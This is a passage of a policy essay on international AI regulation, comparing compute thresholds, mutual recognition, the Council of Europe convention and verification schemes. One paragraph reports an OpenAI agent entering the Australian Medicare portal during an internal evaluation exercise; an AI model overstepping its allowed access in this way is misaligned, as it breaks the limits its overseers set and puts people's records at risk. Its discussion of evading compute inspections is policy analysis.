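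South Korea also uses revenue tests, but to determine which foreign companies need a local representative. Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* explains that the law applies to foreign companies whose systems may affect users in Korea. A company without a Korean office must appoint a representative if it has total revenue of 1 trillion won (about $662 million), AI revenue of 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) or a million daily users in the country. The developer in the last row would need one if it earns its money from AI.

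The maximum penalties differ even more than the thresholds. For a developer with revenue of $2 billion, the maximum is $60 million in the EU, $1 million per violation in California and about $20,000 in Korea. Korea imposes its fine only on companies that ignore an order to correct the problem. According to the International Trade Administration, Korea is also generally deferring fines for at least the first year.

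### The same model, counted differently

Two laws with the same computing threshold can still cover different models if they count computing power differently. The preamble to the EU's AI Act counts computing power used to generate artificial training data. California's definition mentions the original training run, later fine-tuning and other material modifications, but not artificial data. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations for training and 3 × 10²⁵ to generate the data. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ by the European method but may be only 8 × 10²⁵ by the Californian one. If the EU raised its threshold to 10²⁶ to match California's, this model would exceed the threshold under EU law but might not under California's.

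States also disagree about who is responsible when one company modifies another's model. In August 2026 South Korea consulted on a draft notice with detailed rules for the most powerful models, including a requirement to make a first report of a safety incident within 24 hours. Under the draft, a company whose substantial changes bring a model within the law would take on every duty for it, including duties concerning the original training. BSA (2026), a software industry association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, objected to this rule.

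Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and another fine-tunes it with 2 × 10²⁵ more. The total passes Korea's threshold. If the ministry considers the change substantial and the model meets the other conditions, the second company must assess risks from training it never saw, while the first has no duty under these rules. In the EU, the first company is covered because its model passed 10²⁵ operations. The second probably isn't, because the Commission's guidelines generally treat a company that modifies a model as a new provider only if it uses more than a third of the original computing power. BSA has an interest in lighter rules, but it is right to say that the Korean draft puts the burden on the company with less information.

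*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the American technology think tank ITIF, calls compute thresholds blunt and prefers performance-based oversight. Computing power is a crude proxy for danger, and developers keep finding ways to get more capability from less of it, but a developer can calculate it before anyone tests the model, and foreign officials can easily compare two numbers. If each country defined dangerous performance with its own tests, the laws might identify risky models better but be much harder to compare.

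### Five ways to connect different laws

States can reduce the problems caused by such differences without adopting the same law. The table lists the usual ways to do this, starting with the least demanding.

| Route | What states do | What domestic law needs | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping | Match the requirements of one framework to those of another | Nothing | The American risk framework and Singapore's AI Verify |
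| Shared technical standard | Write one method together and refer to it in their own rules | A reference to the standard | ISO/IEC 42001 on managing AI |
| Equivalence | Find that another government's different rule protects as well | A power to make the finding and withdraw it | California's clause on federal incident rules |
| Mutual recognition | Accept results from approved foreign testers | A power to approve the testers and rely on them | Article 39 of the EU AI Act |
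| Harmonisation | Adopt the same rule | New or amended legislation | The AI Act in 27 states |

In a mapping, often called a crosswalk, officials list every requirement in one framework, look for its counterpart in the other, and mark it as a full match, a partial match or a gap. NIST and Singapore published a crosswalk in 2023, and NIST has also worked on crosswalks with Japan. These frameworks are all voluntary, so even a perfect match would not prove that a company had complied with any law.

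A crosswalk between the EU's code of practice and California's statute would be more useful, because both carry legal weight. It would show a close match on safety frameworks, since both call for a large developer to write one, assess severe risks and follow its own procedures. The match on independent testing would be partial at best. The EU code calls for outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. California requires a large developer only to disclose how far it used outside evaluators, so a developer that used none can comply by saying so. Negotiators could then concentrate on that difference.

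Equivalence goes further because a state lets companies follow someone else's rule. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal rule on reporting AI incidents that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. Developers could then choose to follow the federal rule instead, and breaking it would count as breaking California's. No comprehensive federal rule exists yet.

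The EU has long experience with equivalence in data protection. If the Commission finds that another country protects personal data adequately, companies may send data there without further safeguards. Japan adopted supplementary rules for European data before it received such a finding in 2019. The EU's top court struck down two findings for the United States, in 2015 and 2020, mainly because American intelligence agencies had too much access to the data. Companies that had relied on them suddenly needed another legal basis. The AI Act contains no comparable procedure for general-purpose models, so the EU would probably have to amend the Act before accepting California's rules in place of its own.

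Under many mutual recognition agreements, the importing state keeps its own rule and the foreign tester applies it, so the two states' rules need not be equivalent. For example, a Canadian laboratory would test a product against European requirements, and European officials would accept the result without repeating the test.

Article 39 of the EU AI Act allows a conformity assessment body from a country that has an agreement with the EU to do the work of a European one if it meets the same requirements or ensures an equivalent level of compliance. The article will do little for frontier models, however, because it concerns high-risk systems that need outside assessment, such as some biometric tools and AI in medical devices. Developers of most other high-risk systems assess themselves. The AI Office evaluates general-purpose models itself, though it may appoint independent experts to do so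 on its behalf. This could be a way to use a foreign institute's skills, but it is a weaker basis for cooperation than a recognition agreement because the Commission decides case by case.

Legislatures can harmonise their rules without a treaty if one copies another. New York originally passed its own version of the RAISE Act, then amended it to follow California's definitions closely, which spared developers a second set of concepts. Harmonisation demands much more of states that disagree about who should regulate AI at all. Brookings' *Strengthening international cooperation on AI* strongly favours closer cooperation but rejects complete harmonisation because countries have legitimate differences in priorities and legal traditions. Gilligan's finding that members of one agreement can accept different obligations also suggests that states can cooperate without identical rules.

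### Technical standards and the European delay

Two organisations of national standards bodies, ISO and IEC, write most international standards for AI. A draft standard passes if two thirds of the participating members that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against, so no country has a veto. The process often takes about three years.

ISO and IEC published their best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023. It describes how an organisation should manage AI, for example by assigning responsibilities, assessing risks and reviewing its own performance. Private auditors can certify that a company does these things. However, the standard doesn't limit what a model may be able to do, so one certified developer could release a model that helps with cyberattacks far more readily than another's. Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, allowed a company to use the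 standard in its defence, which shows that a legislature can easily refer to a shared text without copying another state's law.

In 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, to write standards for high-risk AI systems, on subjects that include risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. Once the Commission lists such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. The drafters could not just adopt the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, because it mostly helps an organisation manage risks to its own objectives, while the EU's AI Act protects people's health, safety and rights.

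CEN and CENELEC missed their April 2025 deadline for the standards. Companies complained that they could not prepare for duties without knowing how to meet them, and the Commission cited the missing standards when it proposed to postpone the rules. Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027.

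The EU did not postpone its duties for frontier models. In September, Simmons & Simmons noted reports that the AI Office had already started to use its enforcement powers. Developers of these models could rely on the code of practice, which independent experts wrote in about ten months with comments from companies, researchers and civil society. The code is less settled than a formal standard, but a coalition that needs a common text before the next generation of models should probably copy the way the code was written. The Network's testing guidance is closer to the code than to an ISO standard, because the members can revise it without a worldwide ballot.

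World trade law puts little pressure on states to adopt international AI standards. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers generally obliges members to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, but Brookings points out that the agreement applies only to goods, while many AI standards will apply to services. A model that customers use over the internet is probably a service, so a country that ignored an ISO standard for it would not breach the agreement.

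### The 1998 agreement between the EU and the United States

The mutual recognition agreement that the EU and the United States signed in May 1998 covered five sectors besides medicines inspections. Telecommunications equipment and electrical safety are the most instructive of these, because the same governments got opposite results under the same treaty.

The agreement worked for telecommunications equipment. A European body approved under it could test a radio or telephone against American rules and issue the approval needed to sell it in the United States, and American bodies could do the same for European rules. Both sides spent about two years checking each other's testing bodies before relying on them. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was already letting private certifiers at home issue routine approvals, so adding qualified European certifiers was a small step.

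American rules required electrical equipment used in workplaces to be approved by a laboratory recognised by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). European law let manufacturers declare most such equipment safe themselves. OSHA insisted on assessing European laboratories under its own procedure, as it did American ones. The EU saw little benefit in an agreement that kept this step, and in late 2002 it decided to suspend the part covering electrical safety. The EU later asked the United States to accept manufacturers' own declarations, but OSHA refused in 2010.

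Besides the distrust, the American side had little reason to want recognition. American exporters could already sell in Europe by declaring their own products compliant, so recognition offered them almost nothing. European exporters had much to gain, but they needed a concession from an agency that was responsible for protecting American workers and had no duty to promote trade. Negotiators should therefore check what each regulator would gain from recognition, as well as what each country would gain.

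The two sides did better in 2004 with an agreement on marine equipment, such as life jackets and fire doors. Ships already had to meet rules from the International Maritime Organization, and the two sides' requirements for the listed products were equivalent. A manufacturer could use one side's approval to sell to the other side's ships. Governments had negotiated the IMO rules years earlier for another purpose, so the two sides only had to discuss testing and approval.

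### Aviation before and after the 737 MAX

Aviation regulators rely on each other more than regulators in almost any other field. The country where an aircraft is designed examines the design in detail and certifies it. Other countries then validate that certificate, usually after a narrower review. An agreement between the EU and the United States, in force since 2011, sets out how far each side may rely on the other's findings.

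The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) validated the certificate the same month. MAX crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019 killed 346 people. In both, software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. An international review that included experts from ten authorities concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had not been adequately aware of how MCAS worked.

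Foreign regulators had therefore relied on the FAA, which had relied on Boeing. Every regulator that validated the FAA's certificate also accepted the original mistake, and most had no independent reason to look at MCAS.

China grounded the MAX the day after the Ethiopian crash, EASA a day later, and the FAA on 13 March. EASA then refused to let the FAA approve Boeing's changes on its behalf and carried out a broader review of the flight controls. The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020 and EASA in January 2021, and passenger flights in China resumed in January 2023. The agreement between the EU and the United States stayed in force. EASA still accepts much of the FAA's work, but it has since examined the safety-critical parts of new American designs more closely.

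The system failed before the accidents and recovered fairly well afterwards. Each regulator could stop relying on the FAA within hours, without renegotiating anything, and each had enough engineers to form its own opinion. A country with no engineers of its own could also have grounded the aircraft, but it would have had to rely on someone else's judgment about when to let it fly again.

### Whether AI meets the same conditions

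Recognition worked where the rules were comparable or the testers could apply the other side's rules, where each regulator had good evidence that the other was competent, and where either could withdraw quickly. AI only partly meets these conditions.

The most obvious difficulty is finding comparable rules. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) found no US federal law that applied to systems like large language models and agents, and the accord that technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary. California has a law, but the US constitution bars US states from making treaties and requires them to get the consent of Congress for agreements with foreign powers. In December 2025 President Trump also ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. If a foreign government declared California's law equivalent to its own,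 a federal court might suspend the California law a year later.

Equivalence with the United States as a whole is impossible without a federal rule, but recognition of tests may still be possible. American laboratories already test radios against European rules, and CAISI could in principle test a model against requirements set by the AI Office. Japan's institute could do the same, although Japanese law sets no penalties.

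The incentives resemble those in electrical safety with the sides reversed. American developers need to satisfy the EU, while France's Mistral needs no federal approval to sell in the United States. The EU would therefore give American companies a benefit without gaining a matching one for its own companies. In return, it could ask for CAISI's test results on unreleased models. Washington might dislike having an American agency apply European law, although for more than twenty years it has accepted private American bodies doing so in telecommunications.

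China's rules would be even harder to recognise, although they are the only ones in the table with a numerical pass mark. Under its standard for generative AI, testers sample at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. But an answer can fail because it undermines the authority of the state or conflicts with socialist values. European officials could accept the results on fraud or privacy if they saw them separately, but not the overall verdict.

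Laws also change while officials compare them. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) counts nine bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026 to amend South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect that year. One would let the government designate models that threaten national security or public safety, which would bring Korea closer to the EU. *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026) reports that in November the country's AI strategy council decided to amend the Act and other existing laws before making new ones. The EU can change its compute threshold without a new law, and from 2027 California must review its definitions every year.

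A hacking test for AI agents may stop being informative within months as models learn to solve every task, whereas a certificate for a fire door can last for years because fire doors and fires stay much the same. A recognition agreement should name the approved institutes in its main text and leave test methods to a list that a joint committee can change quickly. Approval of each method could expire after, say, six months unless the committee renews it. If the committee failed to agree, the states would go back to testing separately, which is inconvenient but safer than relying on an obsolete test.

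The FAA's experience with Boeing should also worry anyone who wants to rely on a home government's tests. An institute in the developers' home country has better access and usually more expertise, but its government may want those developers' models to succeed. CAISI and the British institute also depend on developers' consent, so a developer that disliked their conclusions could stop cooperating. The AI Office is more independent because it can demand access, but it has much less experience of testing unreleased models.

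A government can order a company to stop offering a model in the country if it runs on the company's servers, but withdrawing an open-weight model is nearly impossible once thousands of people have downloaded it. States that recognise each other's tests could therefore keep the right to run their own tests on dangerous open-weight models before release, because withdrawing recognition afterwards would achieve very little.

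### Whether the differences are worth keeping

Companies and many researchers want interoperability. Faveri and colleagues define regulatory interoperability as intentional overlap and consistency between rules. They argue that it helps trade, makes it easier for new companies to enter a market and prevents international firms from choosing whichever jurisdiction is most convenient. They also describe companies that no longer know which of the many principles and standards to follow. Google's charitable arm paid for their report, and Google would benefit from simpler rules, but so would a start-up with a small legal team. Brookings suggests that countries could align their regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new products under supervision, so that a developer might need to go through only one.

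The strongest reason to keep different rules is that nobody yet knows which ones work. California relies on publication, the EU on an official supervisor and Japan on advice. If all three had adopted the same rule in 2025 and it had turned out to be useless, they would have had no other experience to learn from. Harmonisation would leave fewer approaches to compare, and so might a shared standard that becomes hard to change.

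Governments can learn from each other's experiments only if they can compare the results. If California and the EU define incidents differently, a lower count in California may mean safer models or just a narrower definition. Shared test methods, and crosswalks that map one standard's terms to another's, therefore make differences in rules more useful. The case for experimenting with different rules is a much stronger argument against identical duties than against common measurement.

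Pressure for consistency can also lower the stricter standard. BSA asked South Korea to lengthen the proposed 24-hour deadline for a first incident report because the EU and California generally allow more time. The rules would be just as consistent if the EU and California shortened their deadlines, but no company has an interest in asking for that. A large market with strict rules can instead raise standards, provided that companies cannot satisfy those rules with an easier approval from somewhere else. For example, several American states adopted California's strict limits on car emissions, and manufacturers preferred to build one car for a large market.

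Recognizing other states' test results can let developers choose the weakest test. Suppose ten states each have an institute that tests for a dangerous ability. Nine of the institutes miss it 5 percent of the time, and one misses it 40 percent of the time. If a state assigns models to institutes at random, 8.5 percent of dangerous models get through. If the developer chooses the institute and all ten states accept its result, the developer may choose the weakest, and then 40 percent get through in every state, including the nine with better institutes.

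Having ten institutes repeat every test also makes it more likely that a harmless model will be rejected. If each institute wrongly fails a harmless model 5 percent of the time, and the mistakes are independent, a harmless model that needs approval from all ten has about a 40 percent chance of at least one wrong rejection. In practice the chance would be lower, because the institutes would share some methods and make some of the same mistakes. Developers would still have reason to complain, and users would sometimes lose access to a useful model.

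Because EU countries accept each other's product approvals, a weak check in one country can put people in the others at risk. A French company, PIP, made breast implants with cheap industrial silicone, and hundreds of thousands of women around the world received them before France stopped their sale in 2010. A German certifier had approved the company's quality system, and that approval was valid throughout the EU. The EU later introduced joint assessments of certifiers, in which officials from other member states take part.

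American officials reached a similar conclusion about laboratories that test electronics. Companies had been sending much of their equipment to laboratories in China, close to the factories. In May 2025 the FCC voted to stop recognising laboratories that China's government or another foreign adversary owns or controls, and that September it took action against several of them. It acted mainly on security grounds and did not need to show that a particular test was wrong.

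A coalition on AI can reduce the danger by letting the state that relies on a test, rather than the developer, choose the institute. It can also retest some models. In medicines or telecommunications, there are so many products that retesting a small random sample would expose a careless inspector fairly soon. If developers release only twenty frontier models a year, a sample of one in ten gives two retests, which is too few to judge ten institutes. States would do better to retest any model that an institute passed by a narrow margin, and every model from a developer that has recently switched institutes.

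## Turning promises into binding obligations

A government that regrets signing the Paris Declaration can ignore it without legal consequences. Binding obligations are meant to make that harder. The EU's members already have them for frontier models, through the AI Act and the Commission's power to enforce it, but no wider group of states does. The Council of Europe's treaty, the only one on AI in general, is still not in force more than two years after it opened for signature.

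### What a binding arrangement adds

A promise that binds in practice has a legal duty, an event that triggers it, a body that checks compliance, and a consequence for failure. Negotiators have choices for each of these four parts.

| Part | One choice, and why | The alternative, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | States reach a result by their own means, so legal systems can differ | States enact a set rule, so anyone can see whether they have done it |
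| Trigger | A date or an amount of training compute, which developers know in advance | A dangerous capability or an incident, which is closer to the harm |
| Checking body | Governments report on themselves, which is cheap and protects secrets | Outside inspectors visit, which can expose a false report |
| Consequence | Publicity and technical help, which suit states that lack capacity | Loss of trade or chips, which can deter a state that profits from cheating |

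A legal duty normally survives a change of government, and other parties can demand that a state stop breaching it and repair the damage. But most treaties let a state leave. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only three months' notice. North Korea gave that notice in 1993 and invoked it again in 2003. An AI treaty with such a short notice period would offer little protection against a government that wanted to train a dangerous model.

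It makes sense to combine two triggers, compute and test results. Compute could determine which models need testing, and the test results could determine what happens next. Belfield (2024) defends compute as a proxy for danger in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*.

Consequences work better if they are automatic. If the parties have to approve a penalty by consensus, the state that broke the rule can block it with its own vote or an ally's.

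### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on AI opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, after negotiations that included the United States, Japan, Canada and eight other non-members. The Convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from member states (Council of Europe, 2024).

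Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, listed 21 signatories on 23 October 2026. Only the EU had ratified, on 15 May. No EU country appears on the list separately, so the three Council of Europe member states whose ratification the treaty needs will probably have to come from the 15 non-EU members that have signed, such as Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. If four more signatories, including three member states, ratified on 20 December 2026, the treaty would enter into force on 1 April 2027. Their first reports on what they had done to implement it would be due by spring 2029.

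The Convention requires parties to make sure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Parties must have measures for managing risks, including testing before first use "where appropriate", and must consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. These duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them.

Each party can choose to apply the Convention's principles to other private companies or take "other appropriate measures", and it can change its choice at any time. Norway has chosen to apply the principles, while Ukraine has chosen other measures. The EU will apply the principles through the AI Act, which it adopted before signing the Convention. According to the Convention's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), a party may not need new legislation, because voluntary measures can be enough. A government that relies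 on developers' promises could therefore ratify the Convention and keep relying on them.

A party doesn't have to apply the Convention to AI activities that protect its national security interests, and the treaty doesn't cover national defence at all. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the security clause a blanket exemption. That is fair with respect to the treaty's own duties, but such activities are still expected to respect other international law. CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* reported that the Council's Parliamentary Assembly had wanted a narrower exemption and full coverage of private companies. Similar exemptions are common in national laws. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found them across its sample and left defence out of its counts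 because many of the relevant rules are unpublished.

Another exemption, which matters more for frontier models, is that the Convention does not cover research and development on systems that nobody can use yet, unless testing them could interfere with human rights. The OpenAI agent that entered the Australian Medicare portal was part of an internal training and evaluation exercise. A government could argue that the treaty did not cover this exercise because the agent apparently saw no personal records, or that it did because an agent inside a health system obviously could have seen them.

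Once the treaty is in force, a Conference of the Parties will discuss problems, recommend interpretations and help settle disputes amicably. It will receive a report from each party but will have no inspectors or power to impose penalties. Each party must also give a domestic body the independence, powers and resources to oversee compliance. This requirement may be the most demanding for a country with no AI supervisor, although such a country can designate an existing body.

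The Convention is binding but imprecise, and it delegates almost nothing. The explanatory report confirms that the drafters did not intend to create new human rights obligations, and the recurring phrase "adopt or maintain" lets a state comply with laws it already has. The treaty's depth is close to zero for the EU. It could be greater for Japan, which would have to find an oversight body and defend its voluntary approach to other governments every few years. The firmest joint commitment on frontier safety is to exchange relevant information "as appropriate". That puts the Convention at level one of the scale, even though it is binding.

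Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) explains the slow ratification with an idea from the lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the treaty "expressive hard law". Governments gained a reputation for supporting AI rules by signing, while ratifying would mean parliamentary work and a Conference that might gradually define their obligations. Signing still has some legal effect, because a signatory must not defeat a treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify.

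### Three designs for frontier AI

The Convention leaves the most dangerous capabilities largely to national choice. Three other designs address them more directly.

| Design | Room for national differences | What someone has to verify | Main question in trade law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification of jurisdictions | Wide, if each law reaches a minimum standard | Laws, regulators and samples of their work | May a state refuse goods because of the exporter's laws? |
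| Conditional market access | Moderate, with shared tests and national pass marks | The model on sale and perhaps the developer's conduct | Are the tests even-handed and no stricter than necessary? |
| International institution | Narrow, with common thresholds and duties to notify | Data centres, chips and models | May members restrict trade with non-members? |

### Certifying whole jurisdictions

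GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* summarises a design that Robert Trager and colleagues published in 2023. Under this design, a new International AI Organization would certify countries, and each country would supervise its own companies.

1. The organization sets minimum standards for civilian AI.
2. Its auditors examine whether a country's laws and regulators meet them.
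3. Certified countries refuse imports that contain AI from uncertified ones, or that somebody made with it.
4. They also refuse to export specialised hardware, such as advanced chips, to uncertified countries.
5. Having both trade restrictions in domestic law can itself become a condition of certification.

International rules on aviation, shipping and money laundering are models for making AI safety promises binding. In May 2021 the US aviation authority found that Mexico's regulator no longer met international safety standards. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones until September 2023, after the regulator had improved. The penalty fell on airlines that had done nothing wrong, which gave them a reason to press their own government for better supervision.

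Certification suits states that want to keep their own laws, because California's system, which relies on publication, and the EU's, which relies on a supervisor, could both qualify. It also needs fairly light verification. Auditors would read statutes and budgets, follow some cases from start to finish, and visit a few developers. However, a country with a good statute and a timid regulator might pass. The 737 MAX showed this kind of weakness in aviation, a field with far more experience of certification.

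The import ban that Trager and colleagues describe looks impractical. A customs officer could not tell, for example, whether an engineer had used an uncertified model to design one part of a car. A ban on the models themselves and on products that run them would be easier to enforce.

Denying chips is a stronger threat. According to Belfield, many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while each item on the main list of controlled nuclear goods has six to 59 manufacturers. Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which only certified states could import advanced chips. "Chips for Peace", a similar plan published by Lawfare, adds a promise to share the benefits of safe AI with states that would otherwise miss out.

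It is unclear which countries the threat of a chip ban would influence. Nvidia and the other leading chip designers are American, so a ban would be hard to organise without the United States and close to impossible to impose on it. If the United States took part, the ban would mainly affect China, which already faces American export controls and is building its own chips. The countries most exposed to a ban, such as Kenya, are the least likely to train a dangerous model. In the United States, auditors would also have only state laws to certify unless there were a federal law, and certifying California alone wouldn't help, because chips and models move freely across state lines.

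The World Trade Organization has ruled on a similar scheme. In the 1990s the United States banned shrimp from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that this aim could justify an exception to trade rules, but ruled against the way the United States applied the ban, because it had demanded essentially its own programme from every country and had negotiated seriously with only some of those affected. The United States then began accepting comparably effective programmes, and won in 2001 when Malaysia challenged the revised scheme.

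An AI certification scheme would therefore be safest if it accepted different laws that achieve similar results, offered every country the same chance to negotiate and gave reasons for each refusal. These features also make sense for a scheme that tries to tolerate national differences.

### Selling only tested models

In the second design, which Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr proposed in October 2026, middle powers such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members would make access to their combined markets depend on safety requirements. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) lists testing before deployment and independent audits among these requirements. The states would also share test facilities and jointly monitor incidents.

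The coalition first agrees on tests and auditors. Each member then passes a law that forbids the sale of a frontier model without the agreed testing and auditing. A developer submits its model once, an institute chosen by the coalition tests it, and each state uses the results to decide whether to allow the sale. States can set different pass marks, but a developer that has to satisfy six separate procedures will find leaving their markets more attractive, so the coalition's leverage depends on how much of the procedure its members share.

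Whether a developer would comply depends on how much of its profit comes from the coalition's market. In an illustrative case, a developer has $50 billion in annual revenue and spends half of it running its models, leaving a gross profit of $25 billion. Testing and audits cost it $200 million a year. It also releases two major models a year and loses some customers to rivals while each one waits for approval. If *s* is the share of gross profit earned in the coalition's market, leaving that market would cost the developer *s* × $25 billion a year.

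| Wait for each release | Where the model waits | Sales lost during the wait | Annual cost of complying, if *s* is 20% | Leaving pays if *s* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | In the coalition only | 10% | $0.28 billion | 0.8% |
| 4 weeks | Worldwide | 10% | $0.58 billion | 2.3% |
| 13 weeks | Worldwide | 30% | $3.95 billion | 15.8% |

If the coalition accounts for 20 percent of the developer's profit, the developer has $5 billion at stake and stays in all three cases. At 10 percent, the developer would accept the four-week wait but would leave rather than hold back every release for three months. Delay affects this decision far more than the fees do, especially if the coalition refuses models that a developer has already released untested elsewhere. A coalition that wants strict tests should therefore invest in doing them quickly.

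Competition makes leaving a market even less attractive, because a rival that stays can take the customers. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. It restored access four weeks later, after adding an age check and clearer information about privacy. OpenAI made these changes for one fairly small market, but they cost little, and companies don't always comply. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its next multimodal models from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation.

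The example leaves out the developer's home government, which may be the bigger problem. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and chip export limits against countries whose digital rules hurt American technology companies. In the example, the coalition's customers pay the developer $10 billion a year. The EU alone exports roughly $500 billion a year to the United States. An extra 10 percent tariff on that amount would come to $50 billion if trade volumes did not change, so a coalition that could win against the company might still give in to the US government.

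Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, considers it unrealistic to pursue such leverage and wants safety advocates in these countries to focus on making the use of AI go well. He accepts that a market-entry rule doesn't formally regulate development, but doubts that the distinction matters much in practice when developers can't feasibly build a separate product for each market. Others are more hopeful. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that some specialists who met in Ottawa would like Canada to lead. On the forum LessWrong, eva b presented a proposal for a binding agreement among middle powers to prevent artificial superintelligence, which doesn't assume that the superpowers will cooperate at first.

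Leicht is probably right about limits on what American companies may train, since Washington would treat them as an attack on an industry it regards as strategic. The case for leverage is much stronger for a four-week test of a product on sale, because countries already require similar tests for medicines and cars. But such a test wouldn't cover models that companies use only internally. The coalition could make access depend on an audit of everything the developer runs, including training exercises, but that would look more like regulating development and make retaliation more likely.

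Trade law gives the coalition a fair amount of freedom. If a robot or a car contains a model, the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers applies. Members must treat imports no less favourably than similar domestic products, restrict trade no more than a legitimate aim requires, and make their checks no stricter than they need for adequate confidence that products comply. Safety and national security count as legitimate aims. For a model that customers use over the internet, the agreement on services applies instead, and a state's obligations depend partly on which sectors it has opened. Under either agreement, a coalition that tested OpenAI's models but exempted Mistral's would have difficulty defending the difference in treatment.

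A formal complaint might also never be resolved. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked new appointments, and it now has no members. A government that loses before a panel can therefore leave the case undecided by appealing, unless both sides have accepted a substitute for the Appellate Body. This reduces the legal risk and makes unilateral retaliation more likely.

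### An institution that inspects

The Call for Control asked UN members to explore an international institution. In an ambitious version, it would work as follows.

1. Governments declare their large data centres, and chip makers report what they produce and sell.
2. Inspectors compare the declarations with factory records, customs papers and cloud companies' purchases.
3. Developers test every model above a compute threshold with common methods.
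4. If a model crosses a capability threshold, for example by breaking into well-defended networks unaided, the developer's government informs the institution within days.
5. The institution convenes its members, which decide on further tests, safeguards or a halt.

Members could keep different rules for models below the thresholds, but they would need the same thresholds and tests. They would also need to agree in advance on what happens if the meeting reaches no decision. If work on the model continues until all members agree to stop it, the developer's government can prevent a halt. If work stops until all agree to resume, any rival can keep the model off the market for years. A pause that lapses after, say, 60 days unless a large majority extends it would limit both kinds of obstruction.

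The draft treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) shows how hard it is to agree on inspections. Parties would report the amount and location of their advanced hardware and accept in principle that inspectors must be able to look for secret facilities. But they would promise only to negotiate in good faith about investigations by independent evaluators inside their borders.

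Training a frontier model leaves physical traces. A run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 29,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 100 days, assuming each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. With cooling and other equipment, such a cluster draws around 40 megawatts, as much as a small town, so inspectors could hardly miss it. But a developer that divided the work among ten sites would need only about 4 megawatts at each, which is unremarkable for a data centre. Belfield concedes that advances in distributed training, or in getting more from less compute, would weaken the case for his institutions.

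Each verification method has weaknesses that other methods partly offset. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) points out that developers can change or hide software quickly, so inspectors who visit a developer may find nothing. Financial records are ambiguous because many purchases have innocent uses, and bank secrecy can keep the records from inspectors. Whistleblowers can tell inspectors where to look, and automatic signals from chips could prompt a visit to a data centre if chip makers agree to build them in.

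*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds inspections of chip factories and records of each chip's owners, but warns that shared export controls are hard to make robust against a member that later changes its mind. Chips that member has already bought will keep working for years. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests fines, market bans and loss of export privileges as penalties. These would deter a company or a middle-sized state much more than they would deter a superpower with its own chip industry.

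Military data centres are an even harder case. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors into military sites but allows states to shield unrelated secrets during a visit. This arrangement would be less reassuring for AI, because a government can switch a data centre from weather forecasting to weapons research without moving any machines. Yet a treaty that exempted national security would exempt the programmes that rival states fear most. An institution could start with commercial data centres, on the assumption that most frontier models still come from companies, but each side would have to accept some uncertainty about the other's secret work.

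Trade law is a minor obstacle by comparison. States can agree to restrict their own trade in chips, and disputes would mostly concern non-members. The Montreal Protocol restricts trade with non-members, and nobody has challenged those restrictions at the World Trade Organization (WTO). WTO rules also have exceptions for essential security interests and for action that the UN Security Council requires.

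### From a loose framework to strict protocols

The Framework Convention's preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues, so its supporters can hope it will develop like the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which started with research and led to limits.

The 1987 Montreal Protocol required developed countries to halve their use of CFCs, the main ozone-destroying chemicals, by the end of the century. In 1990 the parties decided to eliminate CFCs by 2000 and created a fund to help developing countries, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996. They could act this quickly partly because the Protocol has an unusual voting rule, which lets a two-thirds majority tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers. The new limits bind every party without new ratifications.

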